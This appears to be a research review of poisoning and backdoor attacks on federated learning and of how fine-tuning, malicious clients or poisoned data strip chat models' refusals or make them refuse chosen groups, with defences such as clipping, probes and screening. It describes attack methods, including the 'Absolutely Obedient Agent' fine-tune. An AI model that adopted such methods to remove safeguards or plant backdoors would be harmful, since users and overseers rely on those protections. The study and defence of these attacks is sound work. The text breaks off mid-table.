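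Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed much lower limits on the share of clients an attacker could control. Someone who breaks into phones and edits their updates might control 0.01%, while someone who only feeds the phones bad data needs less access and might reach 0.1%. For Gboard, these shares would still mean 100,000 and a million phones. At the suggested $25 per phone, buying 100,000 would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also need to avoid Android's security checks and employ engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that such a team could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might reach far more phones, but would probably be able to tamper with the server as well.

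They then tested untargeted attacks at these shares, using a plain average with no defence. The table gives the model's accuracy.

| Data | No attack | Bad data on 0.1% of clients | Edited updates from 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photos | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues describe the plain average as highly robust on this evidence. That seems generous, since a keyboard or speech recogniser that lost nine or ten points of accuracy would be noticeably worse. The figures for handwriting are also uncertain, because a later part of the paper puts the losses at about 5 points for bad data and 2 for edited updates. The scoring is lenient too, because it uses the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so an attack that ruined the model near the end would barely affect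 the score. This scoring method is reasonable only if the developer tests every version and can return to the best one.

The evidence for norm clipping is stronger. With a limit on the size of each update, the attacks lowered accuracy by less than one point at these shares. Even when 0.1% of clients sent edited updates for 5,000 rounds, accuracy fell by less than five points. In most tests, clipping also protected the model about as well as Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, with much less computation. Krum's computation grows with the square of the number of clients in a round, and a round can include thousands of clients.

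Part of the protection comes from chance. The handwriting test had 34,000 clients, of which the server picked 50 per round for 500 rounds. An attacker controlling 0.01% of the clients would expect to take part only two or three times. This protection weakens as rounds get larger. In a Gboard round of 6,500 phones, the same share would put at least one malicious phone in nearly half the rounds. Protection would then depend mostly on clipping, which would limit that phone's contribution to a tiny fraction of the average.

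### Do the limits apply to backdoors?

Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only untargeted attacks, which they consider more relevant to real products because such attacks affect every user. They found that poisoning barely lowers accuracy, but this is weak evidence about backdoors. A backdoor needs to change the model's behaviour on only a few inputs, so it can succeed without lowering overall accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues accept in an appendix that simple data poisoning can insert a backdoor despite advanced defences.

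Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack on word prediction needed 0.01% of the clients, which is within the proposed limit, but that test did not cap the size of updates. Wang and colleagues got past a cap in the photo test, but their attacker supplied about 1% of the updates, a hundred times the limit. Neither result shows that an attacker with a realistic number of phones could backdoor a system that caps the size of its updates.

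*Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) tests backdoors triggered by rare words in language models. Clipping slowed the backdoors, but at limits that did not harm the model's normal performance, they eventually became almost as effective as without clipping. The attack changes only the embeddings of the rare words, so its updates can be small. Even with enough noise to interfere with the main task, the backdoor still worked about 75% of the time.

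### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test. It ran six backdoor attacks with 100 clients, of which the server picked ten at random each round. Between 1% and 10% of the clients were malicious, and none could scale up their updates. The honest clients had uneven data, and some were slow or lost their connection. The server used a plain average without any defence, which Chen and colleagues consider typical of real systems.

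Several attacks became weaker or less reliable under these conditions. On one tabular dataset, only the rare-input attack from Wang and colleagues worked consistently. On another, an attack succeeded at one share of malicious clients but also ruined the model's normal accuracy, so a developer would probably have noticed. Adding more malicious clients did not always help the attacker. But several attacks still worked most of the time on photos, film reviews and news articles, and the text results matter most for assistants.

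Chen and colleagues also explain why random selection matters. Many earlier studies placed a fixed number of attackers in every round. If ten of 100 clients are chosen at random each round, an attacker would need to control 71 clients to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a round. The range that Chen and colleagues use, 1% to 10% of clients, is still 100 to 1,000 times higher than the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed for edited updates. The simulation has only 100 clients, so even one compromised client is 1% of the total.

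Other recent papers do not consistently use realistic numbers either. *FIDELIS* (2025) tests a defence with 50 to 150 clients, 5% to 45% of them malicious. *XFED* (2026) uses a more realistic 10,000 clients, with 1% taking part in each round, but still varies the malicious share from 1% to 30%. Despite a defence called SignGuard, its untargeted attack seriously damaged the model with 5% malicious clients and left it almost unusable with 20%. For a product with a billion users, 5% would be 50 million devices.

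Opinion has shifted on the original attack. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as less realistic than slow poisoning over many rounds, and notes that a backdoor from a single attacker may fade as the model forgets it. The evidence supports this view for a service with many millions of phones and a limit on update size. The evidence is weaker for a small federation, where a few clients can be a large share of the total. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that banks and hospitals are hard to break into and bound by contract, but they base this on a judgement about incentives and security rather than on measurements.

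### Privacy against inspection

All these defences require the server to have some information about individual updates. Secure aggregation removes that information, because a malicious update looks as random as an honest one once the phone has masked it. The server can't find a median, trim the extremes or run Krum on masked numbers. Even if the sum is detectably wrong, the server can't identify which phone was responsible.

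Clipping can be combined with secure aggregation because each phone can clip its own update before masking it, but a hijacked phone can skip this step. Turning secure aggregation off would let the server check each update, but it would reduce users' privacy. Of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list, seven support secure aggregation and only three offer a robust aggregation rule such as Krum.

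Cryptography can let a server check the size of an update without seeing it. Sun and colleagues point to range proofs, which show that a hidden number lies between two limits and reveal nothing else about it. A phone would send its masked update with a proof that the update was no larger than the cap, and the server would leave out any phone whose proof failed. An attacker could then no longer secretly multiply an update by 100. In 2019, making such proofs efficient enough for federated learning was still a research problem, since a model has millions of weights and a phone has limited power and bandwidth. A backdoor small enough to fit under the cap would still pass, because the proof would check only the update's size and not its effect on the model.

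Trusted hardware can check more than the size of an update. Gboard's newest training system runs inside protected processors on Google's servers, so a hijacked phone doesn't produce an update that an attacker could multiply. In principle, a program inside the protected processor could compare individual contributions and release only the final model. The operator could then use aggregation rules such as the median or Krum without seeing anyone's data. Of the 14 platforms in Chen and colleagues' list, only Huawei's includes trusted hardware.

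An attacker can still poison the training data by uploading false text. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word task, this took between 50 and 250 times as many clients as model replacement, depending on which of their two figures is right. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker could reach only about ten times as many phones this way as by model replacement. On those numbers, moving training into trusted hardware would make a backdoor considerably harder to plant, though the comparison comes from one small model and does not cover the rare inputs on which data poisoning works best.

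## Malicious clients in the federated fine-tuning of chat models

Unlike a keyboard model, a chat model is trained to refuse harmful requests. When several organisations or devices fine-tune a chat model together, each client usually trains a LoRA adapter on its own conversations, and the server averages the adapters. An attacker who joins the group can target the model's safety training through ordinary training on harmful examples, without a hidden trigger or an enlarged update.

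### Training on harmful answers

Ye, Chai and colleagues introduced this attack in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2025). Their malicious clients train on harmful requests paired with detailed answers, such as a question about hacking a phone followed by instructions. Such data is easy to obtain. One source was BeaverTails, a public dataset in which people have marked answers as safe or unsafe. The other was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a freely available model. The team asked the model for questions a malicious user might ask, then told it to answer them without considering the consequences.

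The main experiments had ten clients with 500 examples each, and three of the clients were malicious. The server picked three clients at random in each of 100 rounds. The honest clients held real conversations between people and chatbots, taken from either LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. The model was a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights that had only been pre-trained. It had to learn refusals from the honest clients' data, so the experiments test whether attackers can stop a model from learning to refuse, not whether they can remove refusals that a developer has already trained in.

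Ye and colleagues then gave the final model harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test. The table shows the percentage of answers that a second language model, MD-Judge, classified as safe.

| Honest data | Malicious data | No attack | Attack | Attack, best of six robust aggregation rules | Attack, then repair by the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 66.2% | 26.0% | 27.9% | 84.2% |
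| WildChat | BeaverTails | 43.3% | 12.3% | 14.0% | 82.1% |
| LMSYS-Chat | Generated | 66.2% | 11.4% | 16.7% | 83.1% |
| WildChat | Generated | 43.3% | 5.8% | 10.2% | 72.5% |

The attack hardly affected how helpful the model was on ordinary questions, so a developer who tested only for helpfulness would not have noticed it. With LMSYS-Chat, the model's helpfulness score fell from 4.19 to 4.14 in one case and did not change in the other.

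On a looser measure based on stock refusal phrases, the safety score fell from 79% to 55% when one client in ten was malicious, and to 36% when two were.

### Why robust aggregation failed

The six rules included the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, and none raised the percentage of safe answers by more than about five points. Ye and colleagues attribute this to honest and malicious clients teaching the model nearly the same skill. In older attacks on image models, a malicious client labels cats as dogs, which pulls the weights against the honest clients' updates. In this attack, both kinds of client train the model to answer questions directly and in detail, and only the questions differ. When the team compared the directions of ten clients' updates, the four malicious ones did not form a separate group. Krum wrongly excluded two honest clients.

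The set-up also made it very hard for the aggregation rules to work. Krum's guarantee requires at least five updates per round to withstand one attacker, and the server received only three. With three malicious clients among ten, a random pick of three has a malicious majority 18% of the time. Tests with 50 and 100 clients, still 30% malicious, gave similar results, but no rule can be expected to do well with such a high share of attackers.

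### Repair after aggregation

In Ye and colleagues' own defence, the server trains the combined adapter for another 500 steps after the last round, without examining individual updates. The 1,000 training examples pair harmful requests with safe answers and ordinary questions with helpful ones. The team tried three sources for these examples. In the first case in the table, the percentage of safe answers rose from 26% to 44% with examples from an existing dataset, and to 84% with examples written by Mistral.

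The third source of training data was the damaged model itself. The server prompted it to write harmful questions, then gave each question back to it with a warning that the question was dangerous and a request for a safe response. Training on the results raised the figure to 73%, though helpfulness fell from 4.14 to 3.73. The damaged model could evidently still produce many safe answers when prompted to.

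This repair is compatible with secure aggregation because the server needs only the combined model. But Ye and colleagues applied it once, at the end of training. If a model keeps learning after release, malicious clients can return in the next round, so the server would have to repeat the repair before every new version. The repair also corrects only the behaviour its examples cover, so it would probably miss a backdoor triggered by an unknown phrase.

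### Detecting harmful updates in LoRA weights

*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on two newer models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. It again used ten clients, three of which took part in each round. The table gives the percentage of safe answers when the malicious clients used BeaverTails.

| Malicious clients | Llama 3.1, LMSYS-Chat | Llama 3.1, WildChat | Qwen2.5, LMSYS-Chat | Qwen2.5, WildChat |
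|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 53.9% | 96.2% | 95.0% |
| 20% | 20.8% | 10.6% | 66.9% | 51.9% |
| 30% | 14.8% | 7.9% | 44.2% | 37.7% |
| 40% | 7.3% | 6.5% | 39.8% | 23.5% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 5.0% | 24.4% | 14.0% |

Two malicious clients were enough to remove most of Llama's safe answers. Qwen held up better, but still lost between 29 and 43 points.

Tao and colleagues found that a simple classifier could tell harmful updates from honest ones. The apparent conflict with Ye and colleagues comes from a difference in method. Ye and colleagues measured how similar whole updates were to one another, while Tao and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled examples, so it could learn which weights distinguish malicious updates. Suppose two honest clients change three weights by (10, 10, 1) and (12, 8, 1), and a malicious client changes them by (10, 10, −1). A rule based on distance would keep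 the malicious update, because it is closer to the first honest update than the second honest one is. A classifier could still separate the malicious update from the honest ones by the sign of the third number.

The classifier, which they call a probe, looks only at the model's first layer. It takes the change in the adapter's B matrices since the start of the client's local training and scales it to a length of 1, so that only the direction counts. It then computes:

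s = σ(a · x + c)

Here x is the scaled change, a and c are learned numbers, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 or more counts as malicious. To train the probe, Tao and colleagues simulated honest and malicious clients before the federated training began. They used different examples from those in the tests, but drew them from the same four sources.

The server uses the scores to give each client a weight between 0 and 1, which reduces a suspicious client's share of the average. If the weights in a round are very low overall, it skips the round. There are three versions:

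- The step-level version scores each of the ten steps in a client's local training and keeps a running count, in which older results gradually matter less.
- The client-level version scores only the finished update and averages the client's record over the rounds it has joined.
- The shadow-level version has each client train a second adapter that never enters the shared model and exists only for the probe to examine.

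In the shadow-level version, a client's weight is (1 − ρ)⁷, where ρ is the fraction of steps that the probe flags. If the probe flags three of ten steps, the weight is 0.7⁷, or about 0.08. In a round with two other clients, both unflagged, and equal amounts of data, this client's share of the average falls from 33% to about 4%.

The next table compares the defences with 30% malicious clients, using LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails.

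| Method | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.8% | 96.2% |
| Plain average | 14.8% | 44.2% |
| Best of seven robust aggregation rules | 20.6% | 67.1% |
| Step-level probe | 76.4% | 58.5% |
| Client-level probe | 66.0% | 56.7% |
| Shadow-level probe | 77.1% | 96.9% |

The shadow-level probe restored safety almost completely on both models. The other two did so only on Llama. On Qwen, the best robust aggregation rule outperformed them, recovering nearly half of the safety Qwen had lost. Robust aggregation, which failed in Ye and colleagues' tests, therefore does not fail equally on every model.

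In the Llama tests, the shadow-level probe caught at least 99% of malicious updates and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of honest ones. The other versions wrongly flagged up to 18%. They also became less accurate as training went on, because the shared model changed and honest updates changed with it. Tao and colleagues dealt with this by freezing each client's weight after round 20, which would let an attacker behave well for 20 rounds and then send malicious updates.

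Tao and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Every client must start its adapter from the same random numbers used to train the probe, and a probe trained for one model may not work on another. The shadow-level version also doubled the graphics memory needed, from 20.6 GB to 41.2 GB.

The method is also weak because the malicious client trains the shadow adapter itself. It could train that adapter on harmless text and the real one on harmful text, and the published method doesn't check that the two match. The probe also needs access to each client's update, which secure aggregation prevents. Platforms without secure aggregation could run such a filter, but they give users less privacy.

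### Making the model refuse a chosen topic

An attacker can also exploit safety training to make the shared model refuse harmless questions. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) tested this on questions about men or the Democratic Party and questions from gamers or lawyers. For men and the Democratic Party, the malicious data includes a refused question and the same question about another group with a proper answer. This teaches the model to refuse based on the group rather than the question.

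The main federated tests used Llama 2 and ten clients, all of which sent updates in each of 30 rounds. Some attackers only supplied bad data, while others also changed their local training so that errors on the target topic counted ten times as much.

| Malicious clients | Method | Refusals on target topic | Refusals on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10, average of four targets | Bad data | 58.75% | Under 10% |
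| 1 of 10, average of four targets | Altered training | 66.25% | Under 10% |
| 2 of 10, Democratic Party | Bad data | 95% | 13% |
| 2 of 10, Democratic Party | Altered training | 98% | 2% |

The paper also describes results for shares as low as 1%, but with ten clients the smallest possible share is 10%.

Al Mamun and colleagues tested four defences, including Multi-Krum, against two malicious clients, and the model still refused 91% to 97% of questions about the Democratic Party. A shortage of updates in each round cannot explain this failure, because the server received ten and only two were malicious. Al Mamun and colleagues say the same kinds of defence catch attacks in which a trigger phrase produces harmful answers.

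They explain the difference with KL divergence, a measure of how far one model's output probabilities lie from another's. Suppose an attacker wants a certain kind of response to appear with probability α, and the current model gives it with probability p. The smallest possible divergence is:

α log(α / p) + (1 − α) log((1 − α) / (1 − p))

An aligned model has already learned to refuse some requests, so the probability p that it refuses is fairly high. If an attacker raises p from 0.05 to 0.9, the divergence is about 2.4. For a kind of answer that the model almost never gives, raising p from 0.0001 to 0.9 gives a divergence of about 8.0, or more if the attacker also changes the wording within that kind of answer. In the federated tests, updates that taught refusals were closer to the previous shared model than honest updates were, so they did not stand out to defences that look for outliers.

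Ordinary safety tests would miss this attack too. With two malicious clients, the model's safety score was 90 or above, compared with 95 without an attack, and its helpfulness score changed by no more than 0.05 points. A release check would catch the problem only if it compared the model's answers to the same questions about many different groups. The harm can be serious. In a test on a single machine, Al Mamun and colleagues poisoned 1% of the data for an adapter and then trained it further as a medical chatbot. The chatbot refused 23% of questions from patients listed as South Asian but few of the same questions from other patients.

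Server-side repair is less promising here because the server's operator does not know which topic to repair. General training on clean data weakened the refusals but did not remove them. After 150 passes over 1,000 examples about cricket, a poisoned model still showed 26% bias against the Democratic Party.

### Clients who mean no harm

Private text can damage safety training even when nobody intends it to. A phone may hold angry emails, hateful messages sent to its owner, or a programmer's notes on insecure code. *FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to screen such text before training. The experiment used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion weights, including an Instruct version that already had alignment training, so it tested more directly whether federated learning can weaken a model's existing refusals.

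Ten clients held about 16,000 prompts, and two of them took part in each of 100 rounds. They trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. About 40% of the prompts were harmful, and their harmful answers were marked as preferred. The harmful prompts came from research datasets, so they are probably more concentrated and more directly harmful than what most people have on their phones.

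Each client screens its data with a classifier of 25 million weights. Zhu and colleagues trained it to imitate Llama Guard 3, a safety model of 8 billion weights that is too large for most phones. If the classifier flags a prompt, the phone labels a standard refusal as the preferred answer and the original harmful text as the rejected one. Training on this pair teaches the model to refuse, and the private text never leaves the phone.

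| Measure for the Instruct model | Before training | Unscreened data | Screened data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to direct requests (AdvBench) | 10.8% | 30.8% | 14.0% |
| Success of automated jailbreaks | 67.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% |
| Full answers to unsafe prompts (XSTest) | 24.0% | 44.0% | 25.0% |
| Full answers to safe prompts (XSTest) | 92.8% | 97.2% | 94.4% |

When phones screened the training examples, the model still refused harmful requests about as often as it had before fine-tuning, and it did not refuse more harmless ones. Replacing harmful answers with refusals worked better than deleting the flagged examples. On AdvBench, 14.0% of the model's answers were harmful after replacement, compared with 25.6% after deletion.

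Screening restored truthfulness less well, recovering less than half of the loss. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the model scored 45.8% after training on clean data, 33.9% after training on unscreened data and 38.9% after training on screened data. The classifier screens for unsafe prompts, so there is no particular reason to expect it to catch a false answer to an innocent question. This is a significant gap if alignment includes honesty as well as refusals.

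The screening also depends on the client's cooperation, since an attacker who controls a phone can disable it. It is a defence for honest clients, while Safe-FedLLM's probe checks for clients whose updates seem malicious.

Backdoors can also spread through innocent clients, particularly when organisations train on text collected by others. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026), poisoned examples made up less than 10% of the data and were spread across honest clients, yet the backdoor worked more than 85% of the time. Defences against malicious clients failed, as expected when every client holds some poisoned data and none stands out. In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) look for individual poisoned examples instead. They analyse the weight changes each example produces and combine the findings across clients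 to decide which examples to remove.

### From ten clients to millions of phones

Most of these attacks involved between 10% and 50% of clients, far above the 0.1% limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed for bad data in a large consumer service. If all clients hold equal amounts of data, an attacker who controls 20% of them supplies on average a fifth of each combined update, 200 times as much as an attacker who controls 0.1%.

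The effect at 0.1% is uncertain. Llama 3.1 lost most of its safe answers between 0% and 20%, so the damage does not grow linearly, and the results at 20% cannot simply be scaled down. Making a model refuse questions on a narrow topic may take the least poisoned data. When Al Mamun and colleagues targeted only the Democratic Party's healthcare policy, poisoning 0.2% of the data made Llama 2 refuse 73% of the time. That share is close to the proposed limit, but they trained on a single machine, with many passes over a fixed dataset and no honest clients to dilute the effect.

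Small groups of organisations resemble the experiments much more closely. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe such groups as having between two and 100 members, all of which take part in every round, so one malicious member in a group of ten makes up 10% of the participants each time. They found that bad data was completely ineffective in these groups, but they measured only whether it lowered a classifier's accuracy. Ye and colleagues' attack removed most safe answers while leaving general performance almost unchanged, so the finding about accuracy offers little reassurance about safety training.

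Even if contracts and good security deter deliberate attacks on these groups, unscreened data can still harm their models without an attacker. An open project that anyone can join has weaker protection, since one person might register as several clients.

The hardware in these studies also suggests that the clients would be organisations rather than phones. Tao and colleagues used more than 20 GB of graphics memory to train Llama 3.1, even without the shadow adapter. Zhu and colleagues' model is small enough for some phones, but they trained it on data-centre processors.

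When an assistant learns alone on one device, its owner's text makes up all of the new training data, and there are no other clients to outweigh that text. Robust aggregation and Safe-FedLLM's weighting therefore have no role, but a screen like FedDetox's could still run, because it needs no server once it is installed.

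## Loss of refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data

Training a model on its owner's text can weaken the model's refusals even if the text contains nothing harmful. Researchers have measured this effect in many chat models since 2023.

### One weight, two tasks

Catastrophic forgetting happens because the same weights serve several purposes. Suppose a model has a single weight, w, which affects both its refusals and the emails it writes in its owner's style. The error is (w − 1)² for refusals and (w − 3)² for emails, so refusals work best when w is 1 and emails when w is 3. Alignment training has left w at 1. The phone now trains the model on emails alone, and each step moves w halfway towards 3.

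| Training step | w | Email error | Refusal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 0.06 | 3.06 |

The training appears to be going well because the email error keeps falling. The refusal error rises, but the phone never calculates it.

In real fine-tuning, the error also covers only the new data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a sum of −log P, as in pre-training, but only over the answers in the new examples. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, describe the result as forgetting, where alignment is the old task and the user's data is the new one. Some protective methods add a term for the old task to the error.

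A large model also has ways to learn the new task without forgetting. Suppose the emails depend on w + v, where v is a second weight that starts at 0 and has no effect on refusals. The email error is then (w + v − 3)². Setting v to 2 and leaving w at 1 would fit the emails perfectly and keep the refusals. Ordinary training instead moves both weights equally and ends at w = 2 and v = 1. Both solutions have zero email error, so the training doesn't steer the model towards the one that keeps its refusals. How much a real model forgets therefore depends on the data, the starting model and the training method.

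### The first measurements

Qi and colleagues tested two leading models of 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned both on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They also fine-tuned Llama 2 on LLaVA-Instruct, a collection of instructions and answers about images. They trained each model for one pass through the data.

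They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that Meta or OpenAI prohibits. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the percentage of answers that received a 5.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
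| Llama 2 | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting figures differ slightly because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. In further tests with Alpaca, larger training steps and smaller batches (fewer examples per step) generally weakened refusals more. This could be a problem on phones, where small batches save memory. The damage also varied by type of request, with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently among the weaker categories after training.

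Another test used only ten conversations, in which the assistant takes the name "Absolutely Obedient Agent" and either repeats this identity or carries out a harmless request. After training, and with the same persona in the prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 0% to as much as 87.3%, and Llama 2's from 0% to 72.1%. Qi and colleagues designed this as an attack, but an owner who wanted a more obedient assistant might innocently supply similar examples. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged the conversations, so a phone's filter for harmful text might miss them too.

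### Newer models

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made the largest recent measurement, in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Most runs trained a LoRA adapter on 1,600 examples. Of the five datasets, Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca contain general instructions, with Code-Alpaca's being about programming. The two narrower datasets are GSM8K, which consists of school maths problems, and MedQA, which consists of medical exam questions.

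The next table shows the percentage of 288 harmful requests that each model at least partly fulfilled, as judged by another language model. Each figure after training is the median of three runs with different random seeds.

| Model | Before | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 47.2% | 44.1% | 38.2% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.1% | 25.7% | 27.8% | 28.1% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
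| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 66.0% | 50.7% | 78.5% | 24.3% | 22.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3% | 20.1% | 14.6% | 14.2% | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0% | 20.5% | 37.8% | 8.3% | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.4% | 21.5% | 18.1% | 13.2% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1% | 16.0% | 18.8% | 15.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.7% | 19.4% | 17.0% | 19.1% | 1.4% | 1.0% |

Fine-tuning on medical questions barely weakened refusals in any model, and maths data barely weakened them in seven of the eight. But fine-tuning on Alpaca raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 points in every run. A personal assistant's training data would probably look more like Alpaca than like maths problems, since people ask it for many different things and it usually answers.

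The loss of refusals also depends on chance. After training on Code-Alpaca with three different seeds, Qwen3 14B fulfilled 10.1%, 13.2% and 35.8% of harmful requests. Testing the model on one phone would therefore reveal little about the model on another, even if both had learned from the same data. Training all the weights weakened refusals more than training an adapter did. Llama 3.1 fulfilled between 54% and 84% of the requests after all its weights were trained.

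The loss also came early. In the adapter runs that ended with weaker refusals, compliance had typically risen 9 points after 200 examples and 18 after 400, out of a final rise of 22. A phone in daily use might collect that many examples within weeks.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training a LoRA adapter on GSM8K substantially weakened the safety of Llama 3.1 8B, but in tests by Cao and colleagues, the same model's refusals survived training on that dataset. Differences in training settings or scoring could explain the conflict, but until the cause is known, developers can't assume that a narrow task is harmless.

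In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined which examples cause models to lose refusals. They measured each example's gradient, which shows how strongly it would change the model's weights, and trained models on different sets of 3,000 examples from Dolly. The table shows how often the resulting models answered harmful requests.

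| Training examples | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Gradients near the median | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| Random | 9.8% | 12.7% |
| Largest gradients | 15.1% | 18.4% |

The examples with the largest gradients often had very short answers where the aligned model would have written long ones. Training on them moved the model's output probabilities closer to those of the unaligned, pre-trained model. Bach and colleagues suggest that such examples partly reverse the alignment training, though their direct evidence from the weights is modest.

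Fine-tuning on Dolly raised Llama 3.1's figure to 9.8% here but to 44% in the tests by Cao and colleagues. Training settings, test questions and scoring all differed, so it is much clearer that the fine-tuning weakens refusals than by how much.

### Does the model forget what is harmful?

A model might refuse less because it can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it still can but answers anyway. To find out which, Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier, or probe, on each original model's internal activations as it read requests. They then applied the same probe to the fine-tuned versions.

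At the last token of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including a Ministral model that fulfilled 91.7% of the harmful requests. But a few tokens later, just before the answer begins, a typical version with weaker refusals kept only 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% for the others.

This complicates Alssum and colleagues' explanation that refusals are lost through forgetting. The models still seem to distinguish harmful from harmless requests but are less likely to act on the distinction. If so, restoring refusals might not require reteaching a model what is harmful, although Cao and colleagues have not tested such a repair. A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. With requests from unfamiliar sources, the separation at the end of the request fell to 84% of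 its original level.

### Several tasks in a row on small models

The models above are too large for most phones to train, and each learned only one new dataset. Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) come closer to on-device learning in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*. They trained three models with about a billion weights or fewer (Gemma 3 1B, Qwen 3.5 0.8B and Llama 3.2 1B) on a desktop graphics card with 11 GB of memory.

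Each model learned three tasks in order: judging whether central bank statements favoured higher or lower interest rates, answering school science questions, and doing arithmetic. Each task had 500 examples, and one LoRA adapter carried over from task to task. The training never returned to examples from earlier tasks. After each task, the team saved a copy of the model (a checkpoint) and tested it on all three tasks.

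They also tested every checkpoint on a fixed set of reference questions that never appeared in training, and calculated the KL divergence between the checkpoint's next-token probabilities and the original model's.

| Model | Task just learned | Score on that task, before and after | Average over all three tasks | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Central bank | 22.0% → 54.7% | 52.2% | 3.0 |
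| Gemma | Science | 65.7% → 66.3% | 43.8% | 3.7 |
| Gemma | Arithmetic | 34.2% → 13.6% | 32.0% | 8.0 |
| Qwen | Central bank | 25.0% → 53.3% | 52.4% | 0.5 |
| Qwen | Science | 66.0% → 80.0% | 61.0% | 0.4 |
| Qwen | Arithmetic | 49.0% → 37.9% | 59.1% | 3.3 |
| Llama | Central bank | 25.0% → 53.0% | 53.7% | 0.5 |
| Llama | Science | 64.3% → 78.7% | 57.8% | 0.7 |
| Llama | Arithmetic | 44.0% → 24.3% | 48.5% | 3.8 |

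Gemma forgot the most. Training on science lowered its score on the central bank task from 54.7% to about 31% and barely improved its science score. Its final average was below the roughly 40% it had scored before any training. Llama's average on the two earlier tasks fell by about 5 points, while Qwen's rose by 3.

Arithmetic training made all three models worse at arithmetic. The training examples gave only the final number, so the models may have learned to skip the intermediate steps. The arithmetic training also caused the largest jump in KL divergence for every model, even when the team reversed the order and taught it first.

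After the first task, the three models had nearly the same average score, but Gemma's KL divergence on the reference questions was about six times as high as the others', and Gemma later forgot the most. Across all checkpoints, higher divergence went with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.68), but the correlation was weak in the reversed order (−0.29). Paula and colleagues therefore recommend KL divergence for monitoring but don't propose a threshold at which a device should stop training.

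The study shows that models of this size can forget skills after a few hundred examples. None of its tests included harmful requests, so it does not show whether the models would lose their refusals at the same rate.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

All the training described so far was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers that someone else has written. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that this method causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

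Researchers trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion weights on maths, science questions and the use of software tools. For each task they made dozens of versions, using both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, then tested them on general knowledge, reasoning, coding and following instructions. The model kept nearly all of its earlier abilities when it learned a new task through reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning reached the same skill only by losing some of them, with the steepest loss when the new task was maths.

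The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models, calculated on questions from the new task:

KL = Σ p₀(y) log(p₀(y) / p(y))

Here p₀(y) is the original model's probability for answer y, and p(y) is the trained model's. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C, and all the supervised examples happen to use B.

| Answer | Original model | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
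|---|---|---|---|
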